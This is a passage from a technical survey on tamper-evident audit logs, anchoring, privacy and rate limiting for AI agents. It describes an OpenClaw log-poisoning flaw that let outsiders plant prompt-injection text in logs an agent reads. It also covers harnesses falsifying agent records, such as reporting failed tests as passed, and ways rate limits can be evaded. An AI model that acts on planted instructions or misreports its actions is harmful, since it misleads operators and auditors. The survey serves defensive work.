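In a batch of four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, the recorder joins h₁ and h₂ and hashes the result to get h₁₂. It does the same with h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄, then joins h₁₂ and h₃₄ and hashes them to get M, the root of the tree. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the batch, the operator gives the auditor the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of h₁ and h₃₄. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get h₂, joins h₁ and h₂ and hashes them to get h₁₂, then joins h₁₂ and h₃₄ and checks that their hash equals M. The auditor never receives entries 1, 3 or 4.

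Doubling the batch adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a batch of 100 entries needs seven hashes, or 224 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events was about 3 kilobytes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues seal a batch, which they call an epoch, after a set number of entries. They then chain the batches together. If M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, the batch's fingerprint is

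R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}),

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. For the first batch, 32 zero bytes stand in for the missing predecessor. Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier ones, so a single value of 32 bytes commits the operator to the whole history so far. If the operator deletes batch 7, nobody can reproduce R₈ from what remains, because the calculation needs R₇.

Suppose Nair's deletion is in batch 8 and an outside party holds the fingerprints. The auditor computes M₈ from the entry and its inclusion proof, joins it with R₇, hashes the result and compares that hash with the outside party's R₈. A match shows that the entry was in the batch when the operator sealed it. The tree in the Flight Recorder contains fixed-size records with a hash of each action's details, so the auditor can run this check without reading the details.

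### Whom the checker has to trust

Anchoring a log means storing its fingerprint with an outside party. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to do this, which differ mainly in whom a person checking the log has to trust.

| Method | What happens to the fingerprint | Whom or what the checker trusts | What the parties settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Somebody signs it and delivers it to the other party | The holder of the signing key | Whose key counts |
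| Transparency log | A log operator adds it to an append-only Merkle tree that others can inspect | The log operator, and those who monitor the log | Which log to use |
| Timestamping authority | An authority signs it together with the time | The authority's key and clock | Which authority to use |
| Public blockchain | Many computers keep it in a shared ledger | That the ledger stays available and old entries stay final | Which ledger account belongs to the operator |

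A signed digest is easy to produce, but it commits the operator to the log's contents only if someone else has already received it. Amazon's cloud service, for example, produces chained digest files for its own activity logs, but Bindschaedler and colleagues object that this means trusting Amazon. That objection is decisive when Amazon is a party to the dispute, though Amazon may be independent enough when the dispute is between one of its customers and another company.

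A timestamp shows that a fingerprint existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. An operator could get timestamps for two conflicting logs on the same day and later produce whichever was more convenient. Timestamping is also slow. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends timestamping records in batches.

Transparency logs make this trick harder because anyone can search them for a second fingerprint. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Its logs can also supply a consistency proof, which shows that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's. A dishonest log operator could still show different trees to different people, so independent observers need to compare what they receive. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability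 for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) separates these protections. A signed checkpoint commits the operator to one snapshot of the log, but checking continuity between two snapshots is a separate step. An additional observer's endorsement provides further evidence, which some systems lack.

Anyone who relies on a log operator also relies on its computer security. In May 2020, DigiCert (2020) deactivated one of its certificate logs because attackers might have obtained the signing key through flaws in other software. DigiCert did not believe anyone had misused the key, but an attacker who had it could have signed false statements in the log's name.

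A public blockchain removes the need for a single outside party. At the end of each batch, the Flight Recorder sends R_t and a pointer to the previous fingerprint to a small program on the blockchain, which stores them with the sender's address, the batch number and the time. None of the log's content is put on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this is the only method that doesn't require the parties to agree beforehand on whose infrastructure to trust.

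This is true of the ledger but not of the whole arrangement. A checker has to know which address belongs to the operator, or the operator could anchor two logs under two addresses. Bindschaedler and colleagues want each operator to publish its address, for instance in a signed statement. If two fingerprints for the same batch then appear under that address, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The parties must also agree on how to keep and disclose the entries themselves.

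### What the Flight Recorder detected, and what it cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations of their prototype, each of which added one layer to the one before:

1. plain log entries in the common text format JSON
2. structured entries with the eight fields
3. a hash chain
4. Merkle trees over batches of 100 entries
5. anchoring on a public ledger.

They generated a log of 10,000 artificial agent actions and tampered with it in four ways: editing an entry, deleting one, swapping two, and creating a fork, meaning a second version of the history that splits off from the real one. They tried each kind of tampering at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. The table shows how often the checker detected the tampering, and the delay and storage per entry. The 99th percentile is the delay that only one entry in a hundred exceeded.

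| Configuration | Edits | Deletions | Swaps | Forks | Median delay | 99th percentile | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Structured entries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| With hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
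| With anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

No configuration raised a false alarm. The hash chain's 90% means it detected tampering at nine positions out of ten and missed the final entry, as in the three-entry example. This rate does not carry over to real attacks. A random edit to a log of this size would almost always hit a protected entry, but an attacker who has just done something incriminating wants to change the newest entry, which the chain leaves unprotected.

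The attacks were also fairly mild. The chain detected a change to the second-last entry because the last one still contained the old hash, which means the test program had not recomputed the later hashes. A forger who recomputed them could change any entry without the chain detecting it. The Merkle layer protected the final entry because the prototype compared it with a hash it had stored when it sealed the batch. If a forger can rewrite that stored hash too, the local tree gives no protection, and only a copy or an anchor stored elsewhere will help.

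The log's size also helped, because 10,000 is a multiple of 100 and the final entry therefore belonged to a completed batch. In a log that is still growing, up to 99 of the newest entries are in an open batch, protected only by the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that detecting that the end of a log was removed after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

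Forks are the clearest reason to anchor a log. Both versions of a forked history are internally valid, so a checker with only one of them finds nothing wrong. In the experiment, one recorder anchored the original version and a separate recorder produced the fork. The fingerprints of the forked batches did not match the anchored ones at any of the ten positions. Another kind of outside anchor would presumably have caught the fork too, if the checker knew which fingerprint was authentic.

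#### Delay and storage

According to the paper's abstract, the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, but those totals include what the plain log already uses. The increase over the plain log was about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. A tool call that reads a file or contacts a service usually takes far longer than 27 microseconds. Structured entries alone were faster than the plain log, because the prototype also switched from JSON to a more compact binary format.

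The long delays occur on every hundredth entry, when the recorder builds the tree and, in the full system, also prepares and signs a transaction for the ledger. The 30 milliseconds do not include sending the transaction over the network, which in normal use the recorder could do in the background while the agent continued. On the 38 replayed SWE-agent actions, the full system's median was about 14 microseconds higher than the plain log's 2.4 microseconds.

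#### The price of anchoring

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 anchoring transactions on a test network, where no real money changes hands, and found that each used 91,800 units of gas on average. Gas measures computation on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on the networks built on it. To project the fees, they assumed a price of $2,500 for one ether, Ethereum's currency. They assumed a gas price of 30 gwei (billionths of an ether) on Ethereum itself and 0.01 gwei on a layer-2 network, a cheaper network that relies on Ethereum for final settlement.

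| Entries per batch | Exposed period at one entry per second | Layer-2 fees per 100,000 entries | Ethereum fees per 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $4.59 | $13,770 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The exposed period is the stretch of recent history an intruder could rewrite without contradicting an anchored fingerprint. An agent that acts once per second produces 100,000 entries in about 28 hours. At that rate, anchoring batches of 100 entries directly on Ethereum would cost thousands of dollars a day, while using a layer-2 network would cost a few dollars. The paper's summary associates a cost of $2.30 with exposed periods of under a minute, but its table gives 100 seconds at that price and 50 seconds at $4.59. The difference hardly matters at these prices. The fee assumptions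 matter more, because gas prices fluctuate and a hundredfold rise would turn $2.30 into $230.

The evidence for the system as a whole is weaker than the table of perfect scores suggests. Apart from the 38 SWE-agent actions, all the logs were artificial, and the researchers ran the tampering test only once. They did not test signed digests, timestamps or any other alternative to the blockchain. Of the configurations they evaluated, only anchoring on a ledger allowed a neutral check, but it was also the only one that involved an outside party. The experiment therefore supports anchoring over no anchoring, but it provides no measurements that favor a blockchain over a cheaper anchor.

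### Why an intact log can still be false

A hash covers whatever the recorder wrote, even if it is false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They gave its harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls and writes the record, a hash chain over its own entries, then made it record the model's output falsely. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

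This can happen without malice. The same researchers ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent and found tool calls missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The resulting records looked complete, and a hash chain would have preserved them without revealing the missing calls.

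A check that uses only the log cannot detect an action that was never logged. If an agent sends an extra email without logging it, the log is identical to what it would have been had the email not been sent. For this reason, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats integrity and completeness as separate conditions, and proves under explicit assumptions that a claim about all of an agent's actions cannot be supported without evidence of completeness.

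Zhao's example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. If the log of approvals is complete, one email that the mail gateway delivered without a valid approval contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs a full list of outgoing emails from a source other than the agent. Without that list, the claim is undecidable, however good the signatures on the agent's own log are.

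Dai and colleagues built such a second source, a ledger that the harness could not write to. It logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Checking the record against the ledger, and the ledger against the record, exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test, with the rules fixed before any runs, this comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The best AI model that read records without the ledger detected only about half of the alterations, and a panel of people detected 37%.

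The second source can also miss tampering. When the researchers made a harness report a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in the record, the false result also entered the ledger's log of model traffic. The change was detectable only because the ledger had separately logged the test program's exit code, which signals success or failure. That code is the ledger's only check on a run's last output, so an edit there that is consistent with the exit code would go unnoticed. An operator could also falsify the ledger. Dai and colleagues tested a safeguard against this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. These tests covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer work inside company systems remains untested.

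Another approach is to withhold permission for an action until its log entry is safely in storage, as in the system that *No Decision Without a Record* describes. This prevents a crash or a full disk from leaving an authorised action without an entry, but a log failure then stops the agent. waxseal, by contrast, never blocks the agent, and it reports the number of entries it failed to write separately from the result of the chain check. Waiting seems the better choice for an agent that deletes customer records, though a count of lost entries may be enough for one that only searches documents.

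### False alarms

A hash check can fail even when nobody has tampered with the log. The most common cause is a difference in serialisation, the conversion of a structured record into the exact sequence of bytes that a program hashes. For example, one program may write the number of rows before the server name and another may write it after, so the same record produces two different hashes. The hashes also differ if one program writes a number as 1842 and the other as 1842.0, or if one stores an accented letter as one character and the other as two.

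Both programs therefore have to follow the same fixed rules. Sharif requires a published scheme for JSON and forbids all others. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a strict form of CBOR, a binary format, because they consider JSON too ambiguous about numbers, field order and special characters. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats the JSON scheme as one of several possible methods. That seems right, since what matters is that everyone who writes or checks a given log uses the same one.

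The chain can also break when two parts of an agent write at the same moment, because both may read the same head hash and add entries that point to the same predecessor. *enclawed* (2026), which adds security features to gateways for personal assistants, avoids this by putting all writes in a queue. The Flight Recorder also uses a single writer, while Sharif's format requires a separate session for each parallel path.

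Software updates can trigger alarms on a much larger scale. waxseal's documentation describes a production system whose developers added fields to the part of each entry that the hash covers. The new software applied the new rule to old entries, and all of them failed the check. In August 2026 beads, a memory tool for agents, accidentally shipped a change to its database format. When the developers went back to the earlier version, it did not recognise the new format and would not run, and the only way around the error was to disable the safety check.

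waxseal labels each entry with a fingerprint of the format in force when it was written, and checks old entries under their old rules. If it does not recognise a format, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" and not as tampered with. This is a sensible distinction, but somebody has to follow up the unverifiable entries as well. Otherwise a forger might relabel an altered entry with an unknown format to avoid the more serious alarm.

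Hardware can also fail. In June 2021 monitors found a fault in Yeti2022, another of DigiCert's certificate logs. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, reported that a single bit had flipped in the stored hash of one entry out of more than 65 million. Nobody could repair the log, because that would have meant constructing an entry to match the wrong hash, which a good hash function makes infeasible. Chrome stopped relying on the log.

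Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures of such logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Most came from how operators stored or merged entries, two from cosmic rays, and only one from a security compromise. The proportions may differ for agent logs, whose operators could have a motive to change them after an accident. Still, these failures are a good reason to investigate a broken chain rather than treat it as proof of fraud.

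Sharif's draft tells checkers to flag any mismatch as tampering, but elsewhere lists crashes and storage faults among the causes. Its instruction to preserve both the broken chain and any recovered data is more useful, because comparing them with an independent copy can often show whether one character changed at random or somebody rewrote a server's name.

### When a blockchain is worth its cost

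Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal investigations. Nair's company wants to find out why the agent deleted production data, so it needs a copy of the log that neither the database administrators nor the agent can alter. Its managers already trust their own storage team, so a public ledger would add little.

Where two companies have already agreed on an auditor, the same researchers say a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. Even more simply, the companies could exchange hashes of their logs. Schneier and Kelsey described how separate machines could record each other's latest hash in their own logs, so that if one log were changed later, it would no longer match the hashes recorded in the others. Two companies whose agents work together could do this at every handover. If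 each company signs the hash it sends, it cannot easily deny having sent it.

A public blockchain is worth considering when the parties cannot agree on an intermediary to trust, or when people not yet known may need to check the log years later. An agent that deals with hundreds of unfamiliar companies might meet these conditions. Layer-2 fees would then be small compared with the cost of storing the entries, publishing the operator's address and arranging for disclosure. Someone also has to check that the fingerprints arrive on time, because an operator who delays anchoring has longer to rewrite the log. On many layer-2 networks, a single company orders the transactions and could delay one, although the operator can usually still submit it through Ethereum, which is slower.

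## Who may read the log, what it exposes and how long it is kept

Hashes and outside anchors can reveal changes to a log, but they do not hide its contents. A log detailed enough to explain an accident also contains a lot that the operator would not want strangers or most employees to read.

Suppose Nair's database agent listed the 1,842 customers before it deleted them. If the log keeps the full results of tool calls, it now contains the customers' names and addresses. That copy might help the company restore the table, but if some of those customers had earlier asked the company to erase their data, the log would still hold it. An agent that opens a configuration file to find a server's address may also copy the password on the next line into the log. In the attack described earlier, where planted instructions make an agent read a developer's cloud credentials and send them away, a full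 log would hold a second copy of the stolen credentials.

A log also combines data that a company normally keeps separate. Each user's agent may be able to read only that user's mail and files, but anyone who can read the whole log can read material from every user. In its guidance, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, Google treats logs as an attack surface for this reason and asks developers to secure them independently. A log that has the same administrators and passwords as the gateway is not independently secured.

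### Redaction before writing

The easiest way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the log. A redaction filter checks each entry before the recorder stores it and replaces passwords, card numbers and similar items with a label such as "password removed". The filter can recognize these items by field name or by the typical format of a provider's access keys. It will probably miss a password typed in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

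The filter has to remove sensitive data before the recorder computes the hash. If an administrator later finds a password in a finished entry and blanks it out, the checker reports tampering. Write-once storage and copies on other machines protect the log from tampering, but they also prevent administrators from removing sensitive data. The company can make a logged password useless by changing it, but a customer's medical history remains exposed to anyone who can read the log.

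An investigator cannot recover what has been redacted from the log. A filter that removed the condition from the delete command would hide whether the agent meant to delete inactive customers or all of them. Filters that look for long random strings, a common sign of a secret key, may also remove hashes and trace identifiers because they look similar. The investigator could then no longer match the agent's log entry to the database's. Replacing each secret with a keyed hash is one partial remedy. The same secret always produces the same hash, so the investigator can tell that two calls used the same credential without learning what it was.

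Hashing a field without a secret key gives weak protection when the field has few possible values. A reader who suspects that a field holds one of 50,000 customer numbers can hash all 50,000 and compare. Any format that stores short tool parameters as hashes, as Sharif's does, has this weakness unless the recorder mixes in a secret random value before hashing.

### Separate stores and separate readers

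Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder stores each action's full contents (the payload) separately from the chain of hashes. Each entry in the chain holds only an identifier, a sequence number, the hash of the payload, the hash that links to the previous entry, and a few readable details such as the tool's name and the time. A password in a payload therefore never enters the chain, and the operator can erase the payload without breaking the chain.

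The chain may expose some sensitive information, although the paper describes it as free of sensitive content. In a small office, a record that somebody's agent used the sick-leave tool on Monday morning might be enough to identify the employee. Payload encryption also needs checking. The prototype encrypts payloads only when the operator has enabled selective disclosure, the feature that lets an auditor open chosen entries, although the paper's design goals list encryption as a default.

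With two stores, an operator can give different people different access. AAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide to the logging rules of the EU's AI Act, advises companies to define who can access logs and under what conditions. At Nair's company, the gateway's technicians could see the short records, which are enough to notice failures or an unusual number of calls. An investigator could open payloads for one incident after a colleague agreed, and a separate log would record which ones the investigator opened. The agent needs permission to add entries but not to read them.

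Users also need some access to the log. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace, limit and later contest what an agent does with their authority, and they find that few documented deployments reliably offer all three. Without seeing the prompt recorded in the log, Nair could hardly dispute having approved a deletion in production. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's guidance proposes an action ledger so that users could check an agent's work afterwards without the delay of approving every step. The ledger would have to leave out other users' data.

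The main drawback of separation is that it makes the log harder to search. The structured queries that performed so well in the Flight Recorder's tests used fields such as the policy rule and the environment, which this design puts in the payload. An investigator who has only the short records cannot search those fields and has to decrypt many payloads to find the few that matter. An operator could copy more fields into the readable record. For an agent that changes databases, the environment and the policy verdict seem worth copying because they help an investigator a great deal and reveal little about any person.

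### Opening three entries out of a thousand

Bindschaedler and colleagues want an auditor who is investigating three entries out of a thousand to be able to read only those three. Their recorder therefore encrypts each entry with its own key, since a single key for the whole log would let the auditor read everything. It derives each key with HKDF, a standard function that computes a new key from an existing key and a label. Nobody can feasibly work back from the new key to the existing one.

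The operator holds one master key, S. The key for batch t is

K_t = HKDF(S, t),

and the key for entry i in that batch is

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, i).

With 100 entries per batch, a thousand entries need ten batch keys and a thousand event keys, but the operator can recompute all of them from S. Suppose the auditor wants to read the assistant's handover, the approval and the deletion in Nair's case, which are entries 12, 15 and 31 of batch 8.

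1. The operator computes the batch key K₈ from S, and then the three event keys from K₈.
2. The operator gives the auditor the three event keys, the three encrypted payloads, and the three short records with their inclusion proofs.
3. The auditor decrypts each payload, hashes the result and compares it with the payload hash in the record. A match shows that the operator has not substituted another text.
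4. The auditor checks each record against the batch's anchored fingerprint, as for any other entry.

The auditor cannot compute K₈ from the event keys, so the other 997 payloads stay closed.

This protects privacy but can limit the investigation. Three authentic entries can still mislead an auditor if entry 14, which the operator did not offer, contains a warning that the agent ignored. The auditor should therefore ask for the short records of the whole batch, which show that entry 14 exists, when the agent acted and which tool it used. The auditor can then request the key to entry 14.

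If the operator surrenders the batch key K₈, anyone who has it can combine it with the identifiers in the readable records and compute all 100 event keys in the batch. The master key opens the entire log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works in a cooperative audit but not when a court or regulator compels the operator to hand over the batch key. With ten entries per batch, one batch key would open only ten payloads, but anchoring would cost ten times as much. The researchers leave for future work a stronger method that would use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an action happened and complied with a policy without revealing its payload.

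Encryption was not among the layers whose speed the researchers compared, so their measurements do not show how much delay it would add.

### Destroying a key in place of deleting an entry

Encryption also lets the operator delete contents from a log that nobody can edit. If the operator destroys the only key to a payload, the encrypted text remains in storage, including any copies in backups or write-once files, but nobody can read it.

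The key hierarchy makes this harder. Destroying the key to entry 12 has no effect while K₈ exists, because the operator can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy the batch's key material or re-encrypt it under a new key. But by their formula, anyone who has the master key S can still recompute K₈. An operator who expects deletion requests would do better to give each batch an independent random key.

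Destroying a batch key also makes the other 99 payloads unreadable. To remove only one, the operator first has to decrypt the others and encrypt them under new keys. Re-encrypting them does not break the chain, because each payload hash is computed from the unencrypted text. The operator also has to find any unencrypted copies and any event keys that an auditor has already received.

After the key is destroyed, the short record still contains the tool's name, the time and the hash of the unreadable payload. It is unsettled whether destroying the key counts as erasure under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone can link the remaining details to a person. They offer key destruction as an operational method and do not claim that it is legally sufficient.

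### When an agent reads its own log

OpenClaw's agent can read the program's logs to help troubleshoot it. Until February 2026, an outsider with no approved device could use a failed connection to put text in those logs that the agent might later read. A program that connects to the gateway sends headers, which are short pieces of text that describe it. If the connection closed before the opening exchange was complete, OpenClaw logged some of these headers without limiting their length or removing special characters.

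*Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) reports that an outsider could plant nearly 15 kilobytes of text in the log, or more than 2,000 words of English. Kerkhofs works for Eye Security, the security company that found the flaw. The attack works only if the outsider can reach the gateway and an AI model later reads the log. The company could not use the flaw to run commands directly, and in its sandbox test the agent recognised the planted text as prompt injection and refused to act on it.

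OpenClaw's advisory *GHSA-G27F-9QJV-22PM* (2026), republished by CIRCL, the Luxembourg incident response centre, rates the severity as low. That seems fair for a flaw that depends so heavily on how people use their logs. The agent's refusal is less reassuring, given the high success rate that Forkast reported for a different injection attack on coding agents. Version 2026.2.13 fixed the flaw by removing control and formatting characters from the headers and shortening them. A brief instruction in plain English might still fit. The advisory also tells users to treat logs as untrusted input and never to carry out instructions from them automatically.

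Audit logs in general carry the same risk, and filtering headers does not remove it. A log that keeps full tool results contains text from every web page and email the agent has read, including any planted instructions, and a hash chain preserves them unchanged. Cleaning the logged text would destroy evidence of what the attacker sent. An operator can avoid this by keeping the original in the encrypted payload and showing a model only a cleaned copy.

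A company that uses an AI model to look for misconduct in its logs should give that model no tools that can change or send anything. Even then, text planted in the logs could mislead the model into labeling a theft as routine activity. For the most serious actions, such as deletions in production, a fixed rule that alerts a person is safer than relying on a model to interpret the log.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

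Three articles of the AI Act deal with logs, and they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as biometric identification, recruitment and law enforcement, while Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Nair's database agent would probably fall under neither. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it.

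| Article | Who has to act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep those logs, where the provider controls them, for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep those logs, where the deployer controls them, for an appropriate period of at least six months |

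The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and monitoring its operation. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act's most detailed logging rule therefore requires logs to hold a lot of personal data.

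None of the three articles requires tamper evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same point about Article 12, although a legal requirement would help their case. On the wording of these articles alone, a plain text file that any administrator can edit could satisfy the duty. The Act has a separate article on cybersecurity, so a regulator might still expect some protection.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual system logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not meet Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Nair's vague approval prompt is that kind of failure. Recording more of the exchanges between people and AI would help an investigator, but it would also put more of what employees write and decide into the log,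 so access to a fuller log should be stricter.

#### The new dates

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives the old date of 2 August 2026 for Article 19.

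If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying several articles, including 12 and 26, and these guidelines could clarify how well companies must protect their logs.

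The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office powers over the logs of certain companies. With some exceptions, the Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can order a company to retain any data it considers necessary for assessing compliance, and its inspectors can examine and copy records in any medium. A company that destroys keys on a schedule therefore needs a way to stop destroying them when it receives such an order. An inspection is also one situation in which an operator may have to surrender more than three event keys.

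#### Six months and the GDPR

Article 19 and the European Commission's *Article 26* both set a six-month minimum unless other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a legal baseline for a company's retention schedule. Neither article sets a maximum, but the GDPR does not allow a company to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. An operator who wants to keep full payloads for five years in case of a lawsuit would need a justification beyond the AI Act.

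An operator could reasonably keep payloads for six months, keep the short records for longer, and suspend deletion of any entry that is part of an investigation. This leaves a legal question if the operator has to erase a payload early. The articles refer only to "logs" and do not separate contents from fingerprints, so it is unclear whether an operator that destroys the keys to most of a log still counts as keeping it.

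Employees also have an interest in who reads the log, because a record of everything Nair's agents do is also a fairly complete record of Nair's working day. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Where the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (a formal study of a system's risks to people's privacy), the deployer must use the provider's documentation to prepare it. That assessment is a good place to decide who may read the log, before an accident occurs.

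### Guidance from NIST and the cybersecurity agencies

Official guidance specifically for agents is recent and partly unfinished. The US standards agency NIST plans reports under its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems project, and several national cybersecurity agencies have co-written *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Bengio and colleagues cite both on the risks of systems with many agents, including failures that spread from one agent to the next. Investigating such a failure requires logs from every agent involved. These logs often come from several companies, so limiting disclosure matters more than it does within a single firm.

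IBM's AGENTSAFE framework would tie every action, from forming a plan to calling a tool, to a cryptographically anchored chain of evidence. In the companion report, Bengio and colleagues write that this makes audit logs "tamper-proof". That is too strong, because such a chain only makes tampering detectable.

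## How rate limits on an agent's calls work

A rate limit acts before an agent's call runs, whereas an audit log shows what the agent has already done. How much a cap of 30 calls a minute restricts the agent depends on how the limiter counts calls and which calls it counts together.

### Windows and buckets

The simplest rate limiter counts calls in fixed windows of time and resets the count to zero when a new window begins. With a limit of 30 calls per minute, an agent can make 30 calls at 14:02:59 and another 30 at 14:03:00. The agent stays within the limit in both windows but makes 60 calls in about a second.

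*Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) recommends a sliding window to prevent this doubling. The limiter stores the time of each accepted call. When a new call arrives, the limiter discards times more than a minute old and refuses the call if 30 remain. No one-minute period can then contain more than 30 accepted calls.

Microsoft's draft gateway specification requires a sliding window, which by default allows each agent 100 calls in any 300 seconds. An agent can make all 100 calls in the first second and then have to wait almost five minutes, so the specification's claim that this method is smoother than a token bucket and free of "burst spikes" is doubtful. Guan's version also enforces a minimum interval between calls, which prevents bursts.

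The tokens in a token bucket are permits to make calls, unrelated to access tokens or the tokens that models process. The bucket starts with b permits and gains r per second, up to a maximum of b. Each call uses one permit, and the limiter refuses calls when none are left.

This gives a firm bound on the number of calls, N, in any period of T seconds. The bucket holds at most b permits when the period starts and gains at most rT during it. Since every accepted call uses one permit and the bucket cannot go below zero,

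N ≤ b + rT.

If the bucket holds 10 permits (b = 10) and gains 0.5 per second (r = 0.5), an agent can make at most 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 calls in a minute, by making ten at once and then one every two seconds. An operator who looked only at the refill rate would expect 30. To limit every minute to 30 calls and still allow the initial burst of ten, the bucket would have to gain one permit every three seconds, or 20 per minute.

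| Method | What the limiter stores for each caller | Most calls in any period as long as the window | Memory for a million callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | A count and the window's start time | 2L | 16 MB |
| Sliding window | The time of each recent call | L | 800 MB |
| Token bucket | The number of permits and the last refill time | b + rW | 16 MB |

L is the limit and W is the length of the window in seconds. The memory figures come from Guan and assume a limit of 100 calls. A company with a few hundred agents can ignore the difference in memory and use a sliding window to get an exact bound. A bucket may suit agents better, because they often start a task with several quick lookups and then slow down.

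The methods can give different results even when their settings look the same. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026) proves that a bucket with capacity L and a refill of L per minute never refuses traffic that stays within L in every 60-second window. But such a bucket can also admit 2L in one minute, so an operator who uses it to keep agents within a provider's strict per-minute limit would still get refusals from the provider.

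*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for gateways between agents and applications, describes its limit of 240 requests in 60 seconds as a fixed window. But its formula counts the requests accepted in the preceding 60 seconds, which makes it a sliding window. A developer who built a fixed window instead could admit 480 requests in quick succession, 240 just before the window resets and 240 just after, which the formula would prevent.

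None of these methods caps how many calls run at the same time. If an agent may start ten jobs a minute and each takes half an hour, 300 could be running at once. For tools with long-running calls, Guan describes a concurrency limit, which counts unfinished calls.

### What the limiter counts, and against whom

A rate limit may count HTTP requests instead of tool calls. The gateway program agentgateway does this by default, so listing the available tools counts as much as running one. According to agentgateway's *Rate limiting for MCP*, a client typically sends three to five requests to connect, list the tools and make one call. At three requests per call, a burst allowance of 15 requests covers only five calls. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the opening handshake, so the overhead should now be smaller.

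The limiter also needs a key, meaning the property that decides which calls share a count.

| Key | What the limit restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Use of one costly or dangerous tool | Another tool may reach the same system |
| Agent | Calls by one program | An agent that starts helpers may gain a new allowance for each |
| User | Everything one person's agents do | Some scheduled agents have no user |
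| Device or network address | Calls from one place | A thief can change address, and a whole office may share one |
| Session | One conversation or job | A new session starts a new count |
| Target system | The total load on a database or service | One agent can use up everybody's allowance |

Operators can count requests by a combination of identifiers, but some combinations leave gaps. Zhu and colleagues require at least a separate count for each pair of credential and network address, and write that including the credential stops any single credential from overwhelming the system. But a thief who used one stolen credential from ten addresses would get ten separate counts, allowing 2,400 requests a minute in total. Their optional limit for each registered application would prevent this.

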